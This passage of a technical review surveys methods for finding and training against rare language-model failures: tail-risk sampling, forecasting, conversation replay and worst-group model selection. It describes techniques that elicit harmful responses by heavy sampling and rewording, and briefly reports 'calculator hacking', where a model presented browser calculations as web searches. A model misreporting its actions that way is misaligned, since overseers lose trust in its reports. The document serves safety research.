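If one prompt in a million is of a particular kind, a developer would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing even one of that kind. Yet an assistant that receives a billion prompts a day would receive about a thousand of them daily. If the training data contains none, no choice of weights helps, because an absent prompt adds nothing to the loss. The CVaR guarantee does not help either, because the group's share of the training data is zero.

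Reinforcement learning can also miss rare bad responses. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model samples it. If a model answers a prompt badly once in 10,000 attempts and training samples eight responses, there is about a 99.9% chance that none of them is bad.

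Harmful examples can also have a low loss. Suppose 500 of the ordinary pairs in the invented dataset contained dangerous advice that the model already predicts well, with a loss of 0.2. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.035$ would give them no weight, and ordinary training would teach the model to imitate them.

In other cases the training loss never measures the harm. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on various datasets (*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, 2025). The table shows the model's harmfulness score on a safety test, where lower is better.

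| Further fine-tuning data | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3% |
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 64.0% |
| 100 harmless examples in list format | 69.7% |
| 52,000 general instructions | 32.3% |
| 16,000 conversations with summaries | 29.7% |

Only the 100 harmful pairs were meant to do damage, and even there a lower loss means the model has learned the harmful answers better. In the other datasets, the harm appears on requests that the fine-tuning data does not contain. Adding safety examples equal to about 3% of the data lowered the score from 32.3% to 21.7% for the general instructions, and from 29.7% to 2.7% for the summaries. Hsiung and colleagues found the list-format examples by clustering the training data, but they needed a separate safety test to show that the examples were dangerous.

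### Sampling many responses to one prompt

Testing one response per prompt reveals little about rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. For each request, they compared one response, built from the most probable token at each step, with 10,000 random samples. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful response.

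| Model | One response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge decided which responses were harmful, and some of the increase may come from its errors. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests at least once even for a perfectly safe model. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge wrongly flags safe responses less often than that, at least for Olmo.

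Brute-force sampling took over three million responses per model. To reduce this cost, Angell and colleagues shift the model's internal states to create an unsafe version $q$, sample from that version, and correct for the change. If $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimated probability of harm on prompt $x$ is

$$\hat p = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i),$$

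where $\pi$ is the original model and $y_1,\dots,y_k$ are samples from $q$. Suppose the unsafe version makes every harmful response 2,000 times as likely, and 100 of 500 samples are harmful. Each counts 1/2,000, so the estimate is 0.0001. Sampling 500 responses from the original model would have a 95% chance of finding nothing. In the experiments, this method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

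The estimates can also depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of a harmful response rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% under the worst rewording. A hidden cluster could therefore consist of prompts whose phrasing happens to raise the risk, on a topic developers have already tested. The method can measure the risk of such a phrasing once someone has written it, but it does not search for new topics, and it requires access to the model's weights.

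### Training on the failures that sampling finds

Zhao and colleagues bring low-reward responses into training with a method called RePULSe. For each prompt they define a distribution that favours bad responses,

$$\sigma(y\mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ controls how strongly low rewards count. Suppose a bad response has a probability of 0.1% and a reward 10 points below that of the usual response. At $\beta = 0.5$, its probability under $\sigma$ is about 13%. The factor $\pi_\theta$ keeps the search on responses that the model might really give.

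Nobody can sample from $\sigma$ directly, so a second language model learns to approximate it. Each training step then does the following:

1. Sample responses from the main model and apply the ordinary reinforcement learning update.
2. Sample responses from the second model and weight them to match $\sigma$ more closely.
3. Lower the probability that the main model gives to those responses.
4. Update the second model, because $\sigma$ changes as the main model improves.

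Zhao and colleagues tested RePULSe on models with 135 million and about one billion parameters, using 20,000 training prompts. They counted a response as bad if its reward fell below a fixed threshold. On thousands of held-out prompts from the same sources, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad responses than standard reinforcement learning. With the smaller model, this advantage appeared only where bad responses were already relatively rare.

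A RePULSe step takes about twice as much computation as a step of the standard methods, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model in these comparisons. It still did better when training had nearly converged. With a weaker penalty for drift, training takes longer, and RePULSe fell well behind the standard methods.

This is direct evidence that training on rare bad responses can help with new prompts, but the new prompts were of familiar kinds. RePULSe changes which responses the model is trained on for each prompt but leaves the set of prompts the same. It also depends on the reward model to detect harm.

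Another weakness of ordinary sampling is that most samples from a safety-trained model are near-identical refusals. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) start 1,024 responses to each prompt. They keep 256 of these responses after 64 tokens, cut them to 64 responses after another 64 tokens, and complete only those. At each cut they choose responses that are fairly probable but differ from one another in meaning. They make this selection without a safety judge, so a judge's errors cannot affect which responses they keep.

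For responses of 512 tokens, this takes about 106,000 tokens per prompt, a fifth of what 1,024 complete responses would need. In tests, it ran in 8% to 29% of the time needed to generate all 1,024. Across four models and four sets of harmful requests, 64 diverse responses included at least one that was harmful for 96% of requests on average, compared with 70% for 64 ordinary samples.

Hajra and colleagues then used the harmful responses as negative examples in safety training, with refusals as positive examples. They tested each resulting model by drawing 64 ordinary samples per request.

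| Source of the negative examples | Requests with a harmful response |
|---|---|
| No further training | 75% |
| Diverse beam search, an older method for varied text | 41% |
| Ordinary sampling | 36% |
| Diverse sampling | 24% |

The result suggests that the variety of the failures matters as well as their number. But for 512-token responses, diverse sampling generates more than three times as many tokens as 64 ordinary samples, so part of the gain may come from a larger search. The paper doesn't report whether the trained models refused more harmless requests, or whether the test requests were new, so it is weaker evidence than RePULSe's held-out tests that training on the failures a search finds helps with prompts nobody has collected.

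A thorough search has to vary the prompts as well as the responses. On a 32-billion-parameter model, 1,024 ordinary samples exposed failures on only 56% of one set of requests. After a small change to the prompts, 64 samples exposed failures on 99%.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

If a test is too small to contain a failure, its results may still show that one is likely at a larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each test prompt the probability $p$ that it leads to a given harmful behaviour. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. If $p_n$ is the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the forecast assumes that for large $n$

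$$-\log(-\log p_n) \approx c + d\log n.$$

They fit $c$ and $d$ to the ten highest values in the test and extend the line. Suppose one prompt in 100 exceeds a probability of $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third each time the prompts become ten times rarer. One prompt in 10,000 would then exceed a probability of about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 would exceed about 1.7%.

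Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on model-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this accurate are good enough to warn a developer, but when the forecast is 1%, the true value could still be 0.1% or 10%. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less compute than measuring the overall rate of harmful responses.

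The forecasts were also used to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing test prompts. They identified the better use of a fixed budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true difference was more than a hundredfold, they were right 79% of the time.

The forecast assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the most dangerous prompts continue the trend of the ten worst in the test. A separate cluster that occurs once in a million prompts may not follow that trend, so the forecast can miss it.

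*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of severe failures by searching for them in stages. The method sends random prompts to a model, keeps the fraction $p_0$ with the most severe responses, and generates variations of these prompts that get responses at least as severe. It repeats this until some responses pass a target severity. If $p_0 = 0.1$ and 30% of the prompts pass the target after two stages, the estimated probability that a random prompt passes it is $0.1^2 \times 0.3$, or 0.3%.

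This method estimated the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 queries, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It doesn't need access to the model's weights, and developers can read the prompts it finds. But the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, so developers can use the probabilities to compare models, but not as failure rates among users. The method also needs a graded measure of severity, such as length, because classifying responses only as safe or unsafe leaves no intermediate stages to guide the search.

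### Clustering and replaying real conversations

User conversations can contain kinds of prompts that no tester thought of. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying these conversations. A language model extracts a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and the system clusters the descriptions with $k$-means. A model then gives each cluster a title and a summary. Staff can browse a map of the clusters and investigate worrying ones. One run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

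Rare clusters can still disappear because the system protects privacy by removing clusters with few users or few conversations, for example fewer than 50, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026). At that threshold, the system would need to process about 50 million conversations to keep a kind of prompt that occurs once in a million, which would cost about $24,000 at the same price. Those prompts would also have to form their own cluster, and $k$-means can miss small ones. Someone must still check whether the answers were bad, because clustering by topic shows only what people ask.

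OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations up to a user's message and letting a new model write the next response. Automatic graders count known kinds of misbehaviour in these responses, and a separate audit looks for new kinds. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying information removed.

The audit would have found "calculator hacking" before the model's release. In this behaviour, a model used its browser as a calculator but presented this as a web search. It is the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in this traffic. This result is encouraging, but it concerns one relatively common failure, and the test was retrospective.

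The estimated rates were less reliable. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, their forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they were better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay and real use, which engineers may be able to fix.

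OpenAI does not expect replaying conversations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of one million. The replay also left out conversations with file attachments and all business accounts, so it would miss a cluster found only in those conversations. These reports measure how well replaying predicts misbehaviour, but they don't test whether training on the failures it finds reduces that misbehaviour.

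Outside researchers can use public conversations instead of private ones. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 public conversations, their estimates of failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not reveal the same failures as recent ones, because people now use AI differently.

### How search compares with reweighting

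Observing use is the only approach here that can find a kind of prompt nobody thought to write, and it can do so only after users have sent such prompts. Sampling responses and reweighting are both limited to the prompts a developer already has. Even past conversations can miss prompts that people will send only once a new model has new abilities.

Reweighting also gives a developer examples to inspect. In the invented dataset, a developer who read 50 random pairs from the worst 3.5% would find about seven from the hidden cluster. But the other 43 would have wrong labels, and the developer would have to notice what the seven had in common. A cluster of conversations is easier to recognize because it comes with a title and similar examples. Results from response sampling are also easy to read, since each is a known prompt with a bad response.

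Wrong labels in the training data do not affect how conversations are grouped into topic clusters. When a search uses a judge or reward model, however, that model's mistakes act like wrong labels. If a failure occurs once in 200,000 responses and the judge wrongly flags one good response in 1,000, it raises about 200 false alarms for every real failure. This is a much worse ratio than the six wrong labels per cluster pair in the invented dataset. Training automatically on everything the judge flags would mostly teach the model to avoid good responses. Zhao and colleagues set a strict reward threshold to reduce such errors, and accepted that they would miss some bad responses.

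Checking flagged responses by hand before training is practical for hundreds of responses but not for millions. Once someone confirms that the model fails on a kind of prompt, developers can collect more examples, write correct responses and label the group so that Group DRO can protect it.

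## Checking for improvement without group labels

A developer who has labelled a group can easily measure whether training helped it. Without labels, the developer has no group score to compare and no obvious way to choose settings such as $\alpha$ in CVaR or the upweighting factor in JTT. Most experiments with these methods avoid this problem by using group labels in the validation data, so their results show what a method can do for a group that someone has already identified.

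### How much the tuning labels contribute

Liu and colleagues measured this dependence in 2021. They used the validation set to tune JTT, which gives more weight to the examples a first model got wrong, and two other methods. They tuned each method once for worst-group accuracy and once for average accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
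|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | not reported | 47.2% | not reported |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

When tuned for the average, all three methods did worse than ordinary training (ERM) on both datasets, but Liu and colleagues had tuned ERM with group labels. Compared with the weaker ERM models of Sagawa and colleagues (60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA), JTT without group labels was about as good, and Learning from Failure was much worse. Tuning for the average typically led to weaker regularization and longer training, and long training can cancel the effect of the weights.

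JTT needed few validation examples with group labels. Its worst-group accuracy hardly changed with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images) or a twentieth of the CelebA set (993 images, of which only about nine would be blond men). It fell to 76.0% with a twentieth of the Waterbirds set. Labelling a thousand examples takes little work, but someone must first know which property to label.

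Researchers still tune with group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every model by worst-group accuracy, even for methods that train without group labels. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses worst-group validation accuracy to set the robustness level for CVaR and χ²-DRO. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* tunes its group-based baselines on true groups where the data have them and on estimated groups elsewhere.

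### Selecting the model with the lowest CVaR

Choosing a stopping point by CVaR can miss the model that does best on the worst group, even though CVaR bounds the loss of every sufficiently large group. Zhai and colleagues tested three rules for choosing the stopping point on CelebA without group labels: average accuracy, CVaR and the DORO objective. Under all three, CVaR-DORO lost its advantage over ERM, which had higher worst-group accuracy than any of the robust methods. With χ²-DRO, worst-group accuracy was 63.4% when they chose the stopping point with group labels, but between 20.7% and 25.5% under the other rules.

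CVaR is only an upper bound on the worst group's loss, so a model with a lower CVaR can have a higher loss on that group. Suppose the validation data have the same mix as the invented dataset, and $\alpha = 0.005$. A model that corrects its errors on the hidden cluster but has a loss of 3.0 on the wrong labels has a CVaR of 3.0. A less confident model might have a loss of 2.7 on the wrong labels and still have a loss of 2.0 on the cluster. Its CVaR is 2.7, so the rule would choose it.

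Zhai and colleagues also point out that, without assumptions about the groups, no selection rule is provably better than choosing the model with the highest average accuracy. If a rule picks a model that makes more errors than the most accurate one, the chosen model must get some prompts wrong that the most accurate model gets right. If those prompts are the hidden group, the rule has made the wrong choice. A rule may still work well on the groups that occur in practice.

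### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

In classification, the developer knows each example's class and can select the model that does best on its worst class. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this rule in *Change is Hard*, training over 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. On six of the datasets, they used several rules to decide when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with stopping when that accuracy was highest.

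| Rule for stopping | CelebA | CivilComments | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Smallest accuracy difference between classes | 6.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

The second rule comes from *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023), which found that it cost little or no worst-group accuracy.

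Better selection did not make the methods for hidden groups much better than ERM. When Yang and colleagues tuned on worst-class accuracy without group labels, average worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets was 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for JTT, 57.8% for CVaR and 52.9% for Learning from Failure. Resampling the data to balance the classes reached 64.3%. JTT scored 48.3% on CelebA, compared with 81.1% in the 2021 study. The two studies searched different settings, so the lack of group labels may not explain the whole difference.

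Worst-class accuracy suits these benchmarks because each failing group belongs to one class, often the rarer one. It would not reveal a cluster that makes up 0.5% of the data and belongs to a class with half of the data, because failing on the entire cluster would lower that class's accuracy by only one percentage point. Free-text responses and preference pairs don't have classes. Yang and colleagues also found that current algorithms helped mainly where a misleading cue or a rare class caused the problem. They saw little improvement where some kinds of input were simply rare, which is the closest of their categories to a hidden cluster of prompts.

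### Selecting on inferred groups

Other methods estimate groups in the validation data and select the model that does best on them. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) assigns validation images to the clusters it found in training. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) trains a deliberately biased model and forms a group for each combination of true label and that model's prediction. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) trains two models on separate halves of the training data and pushes each to repeat the other's confident mistakes. It chooses their settings by the number of mistakes they repeat, then uses their errors to assign groups in both the training and validation data.

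Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, checked how closely such an estimate follows true worst-group accuracy. Their model sorts images into "easy" and "hard" branches, depending on whether it classified them correctly earlier in training. The estimate is the lowest validation accuracy of any branch. During training, its rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy was 0.92 on CelebA and 0.87 on Waterbirds, but only 0.43 on the digit dataset with most of the 8s removed.

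The estimate therefore worked worst on the dataset most like the invented one. Garg and colleagues explain that the model already classified many 8s correctly, so the hard branch did not closely match the 8s. Their method reached 93.7% on the worst digit, no better than ERM's 93.9%.

Wrong labels in the validation data can mislead model selection when the groups come from a model's errors. Suppose the invented dataset had two possible labels, and all 3,500 high-loss examples formed one group. A model that classified everything correctly would agree with only 500 of the recorded labels in that group and score 14%. A model that guessed at random would score about 50% in every group, so selecting by worst-group score would choose the random model.

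### When the best worst-group score is a matter of chance

Even with correct group labels, a higher worst-group score can be misleading. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, November 2026) examines this problem in a setting where the language model stays fixed and an optimizer searches for a written instruction that helps it classify texts better. The study uses known groups and no fine-tuning, but the same statistical problem arises when someone trains many models and reports the best one.

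For each group, they average the accuracy on the two labels. This matters because a toxicity classifier could otherwise improve on toxic comments simply by flagging more of everything. The worst-group score is the lowest of these averages, and an instruction's gain is its score minus that of the starting instruction. Even if no instruction is really better than the first, some will look better on a finite test set, and the best of them will show a positive gain. Marchenko and Somov estimate this chance gain as follows:

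1. Draw a new test set at random from the real one, with repeats allowed, and score all the instructions on it.
2. Compute each instruction's gain and subtract its gain on the real test set. The results now vary around zero, as they would if no instruction were better.
3. Record the largest result.
4. Repeat this 4,000 times and take the average.

The table compares this chance baseline with the real gains, in percentage points, for the language model Gemma 3 12B.

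| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Toxicity in six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Gain of the best instruction | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Average gain expected by chance | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Gain that chance exceeds 5% of the time | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Only the gain on MultiNLI is clearly larger than chance would produce. On CivilComments, the best of 36 instructions gained less than the best would gain by chance, on average, if all 36 were equally good.

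The worst-group score can also hide a real improvement. In the multilingual test, the model initially did worst on Amharic. One instruction raised the Amharic score by 6.1 points, but German then became the worst language and the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points. If $g_0$ is the group that was worst at the start, then

$$\text{gain in worst-group score} \;\le\; \text{gain on } g_0,$$

because the new minimum cannot be higher than the new score of $g_0$.

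Dividing the test data into more groups makes each group's score noisier. When Marchenko and Somov treated the MultiNLI test set as a single group, 17 of 22 optimized instructions were significantly better than the starting one. They then split the same examples into ten random groups and compared worst-group scores. The differences were typically as large as before, but none of the gains was still significant.

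They took the four instructions that had significantly helped the initially worst group and tried them on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains held on either model, and three of the eight results were significant losses. The optimizer had probably fitted the instructions to Gemma's errors. The sample is small and comes from only two benchmarks. Fine-tuning also changes the model itself, so its gains may not be as fragile.

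Marchenko and Somov recommend seven checks, of which the first six need only existing predictions. Adapted to fine-tuning, they are:

- Score the models on the whole test set, to see whether training improved anything before any division into groups.
- Repeat the comparison with random groups of the same size.
- Compare the best gain with the chance baseline for the number of models tried.
- Resample the test data and count how often the same group stays the worst.
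- Report the number of groups and the width of the confidence intervals, and see whether the result holds with a different number of groups.
- Report the gain on the initially worst group next to the gain in the worst-group score.
- Repeat the training with another base model.

### How many test prompts a rare group needs

A random test set of 10,000 prompts contains about 50 from a cluster that makes up 0.5% of use. If the model fails on 10% of that cluster, the standard error of the measured failure rate is

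$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{50}} \approx 0.042,$$

or about 4 percentage points. With five failures in 50 prompts, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%.

Fifty prompts are enough to show that a model has gone from failing on the whole cluster to failing on a tenth of it, but detecting smaller improvements takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5%, a developer would need about 430 cluster prompts for each model, which means a random test set of about 86,000. Testing both models on the same prompts would reduce this number somewhat. The overall failure rate wouldn't reveal the improvement, because it would change by only 0.025 points.

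Choosing among many models makes the problem worse. Suppose ten models all fail on 10% of the cluster, and their errors are independent. On 50 prompts, the best would show a failure rate of about 4% on average, which looks like a large improvement.

The same noise affects tuning. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) attributes unstable results to validation sets with only two examples per minority group. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that tuning on worst-group performance works when validation data are plentiful, but that tuning on the overall loss is often more reliable when they are scarce. For a rare group, a developer may therefore have to choose between a noisy estimate of that group's performance and the overall loss, which is more precise but doesn't measure the group separately.

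### An experiment to separate finding groups from fitting noise

An experimenter who plants both the rare clusters and the wrong labels knows where they are and can measure how a method treats each. One could start with about 100,000 fine-tuning pairs whose responses have been checked, and add ten clusters of 100 to 1,000 pairs each. Each cluster would teach a rule that the pretrained model can't know, such as a dangerous interaction between an invented drug and a common medicine. The prompts in some clusters should share a topic, and those in others only a way of phrasing requests, since phrasing may be harder to detect. An ERM run would confirm that the model fails on the planted clusters.

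The experimenter would then add wrong responses in a controlled way. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* has a suitable noise model, in which each group $g$ has its own error rate $\eta_g$. The same 3,000 errors could be spread across all 100,000 pairs, a rate of 3%, or confined to a single topic with 10,000 pairs, a rate of 30%. A third version would put errors in the planted clusters. The experimenter would vary the placement because the paper reports that a label-repair method based on nearest neighbours works much less well when the errors are concentrated in minority groups.

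The wrong responses should mostly be inconsistent with one another, because errors that all follow one false rule would look just like a planted cluster.

The researchers should tune every method, including ERM, without using the cluster labels. Each method would get the same number of trials and a validation set with the same kinds of errors, and the researchers would record their final choice before looking at any cluster results. A further run that upweights random examples would show how much of a gain comes from uneven weights alone, and a run of Group DRO with the true clusters would show how much improvement is possible.

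For the test, the experimenter would write new prompts for every cluster, with different wording and checked answers. Knowing the rule behind each cluster, the experimenter can write 430 prompts instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. The test should also include ordinary prompts and new prompts from the topic where errors are concentrated, to check whether the model has become worse on them.

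| Explanation | Failures on new cluster prompts | Wrong training responses that the model reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| The method finds the group | Fall well below ERM's, even with added errors | About as many as under ERM |
| The method fits noise | Fall little or rise once errors are added | More than under ERM |
| Uneven weights help in general | Fall about as much with random upweighting | No clear prediction |

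Measuring the share of training weight on each cluster and on the wrong responses would show directly what the method selected. Repeating the experiment with different clusters and random seeds would give the baseline expected by chance.

Clusters planted to test a method are probably more uniform than natural ones, so they may be easier to find. A method that fails the test is unlikely to protect a real hidden cluster, and even one that passes would still need a trial on failures that developers found in use.
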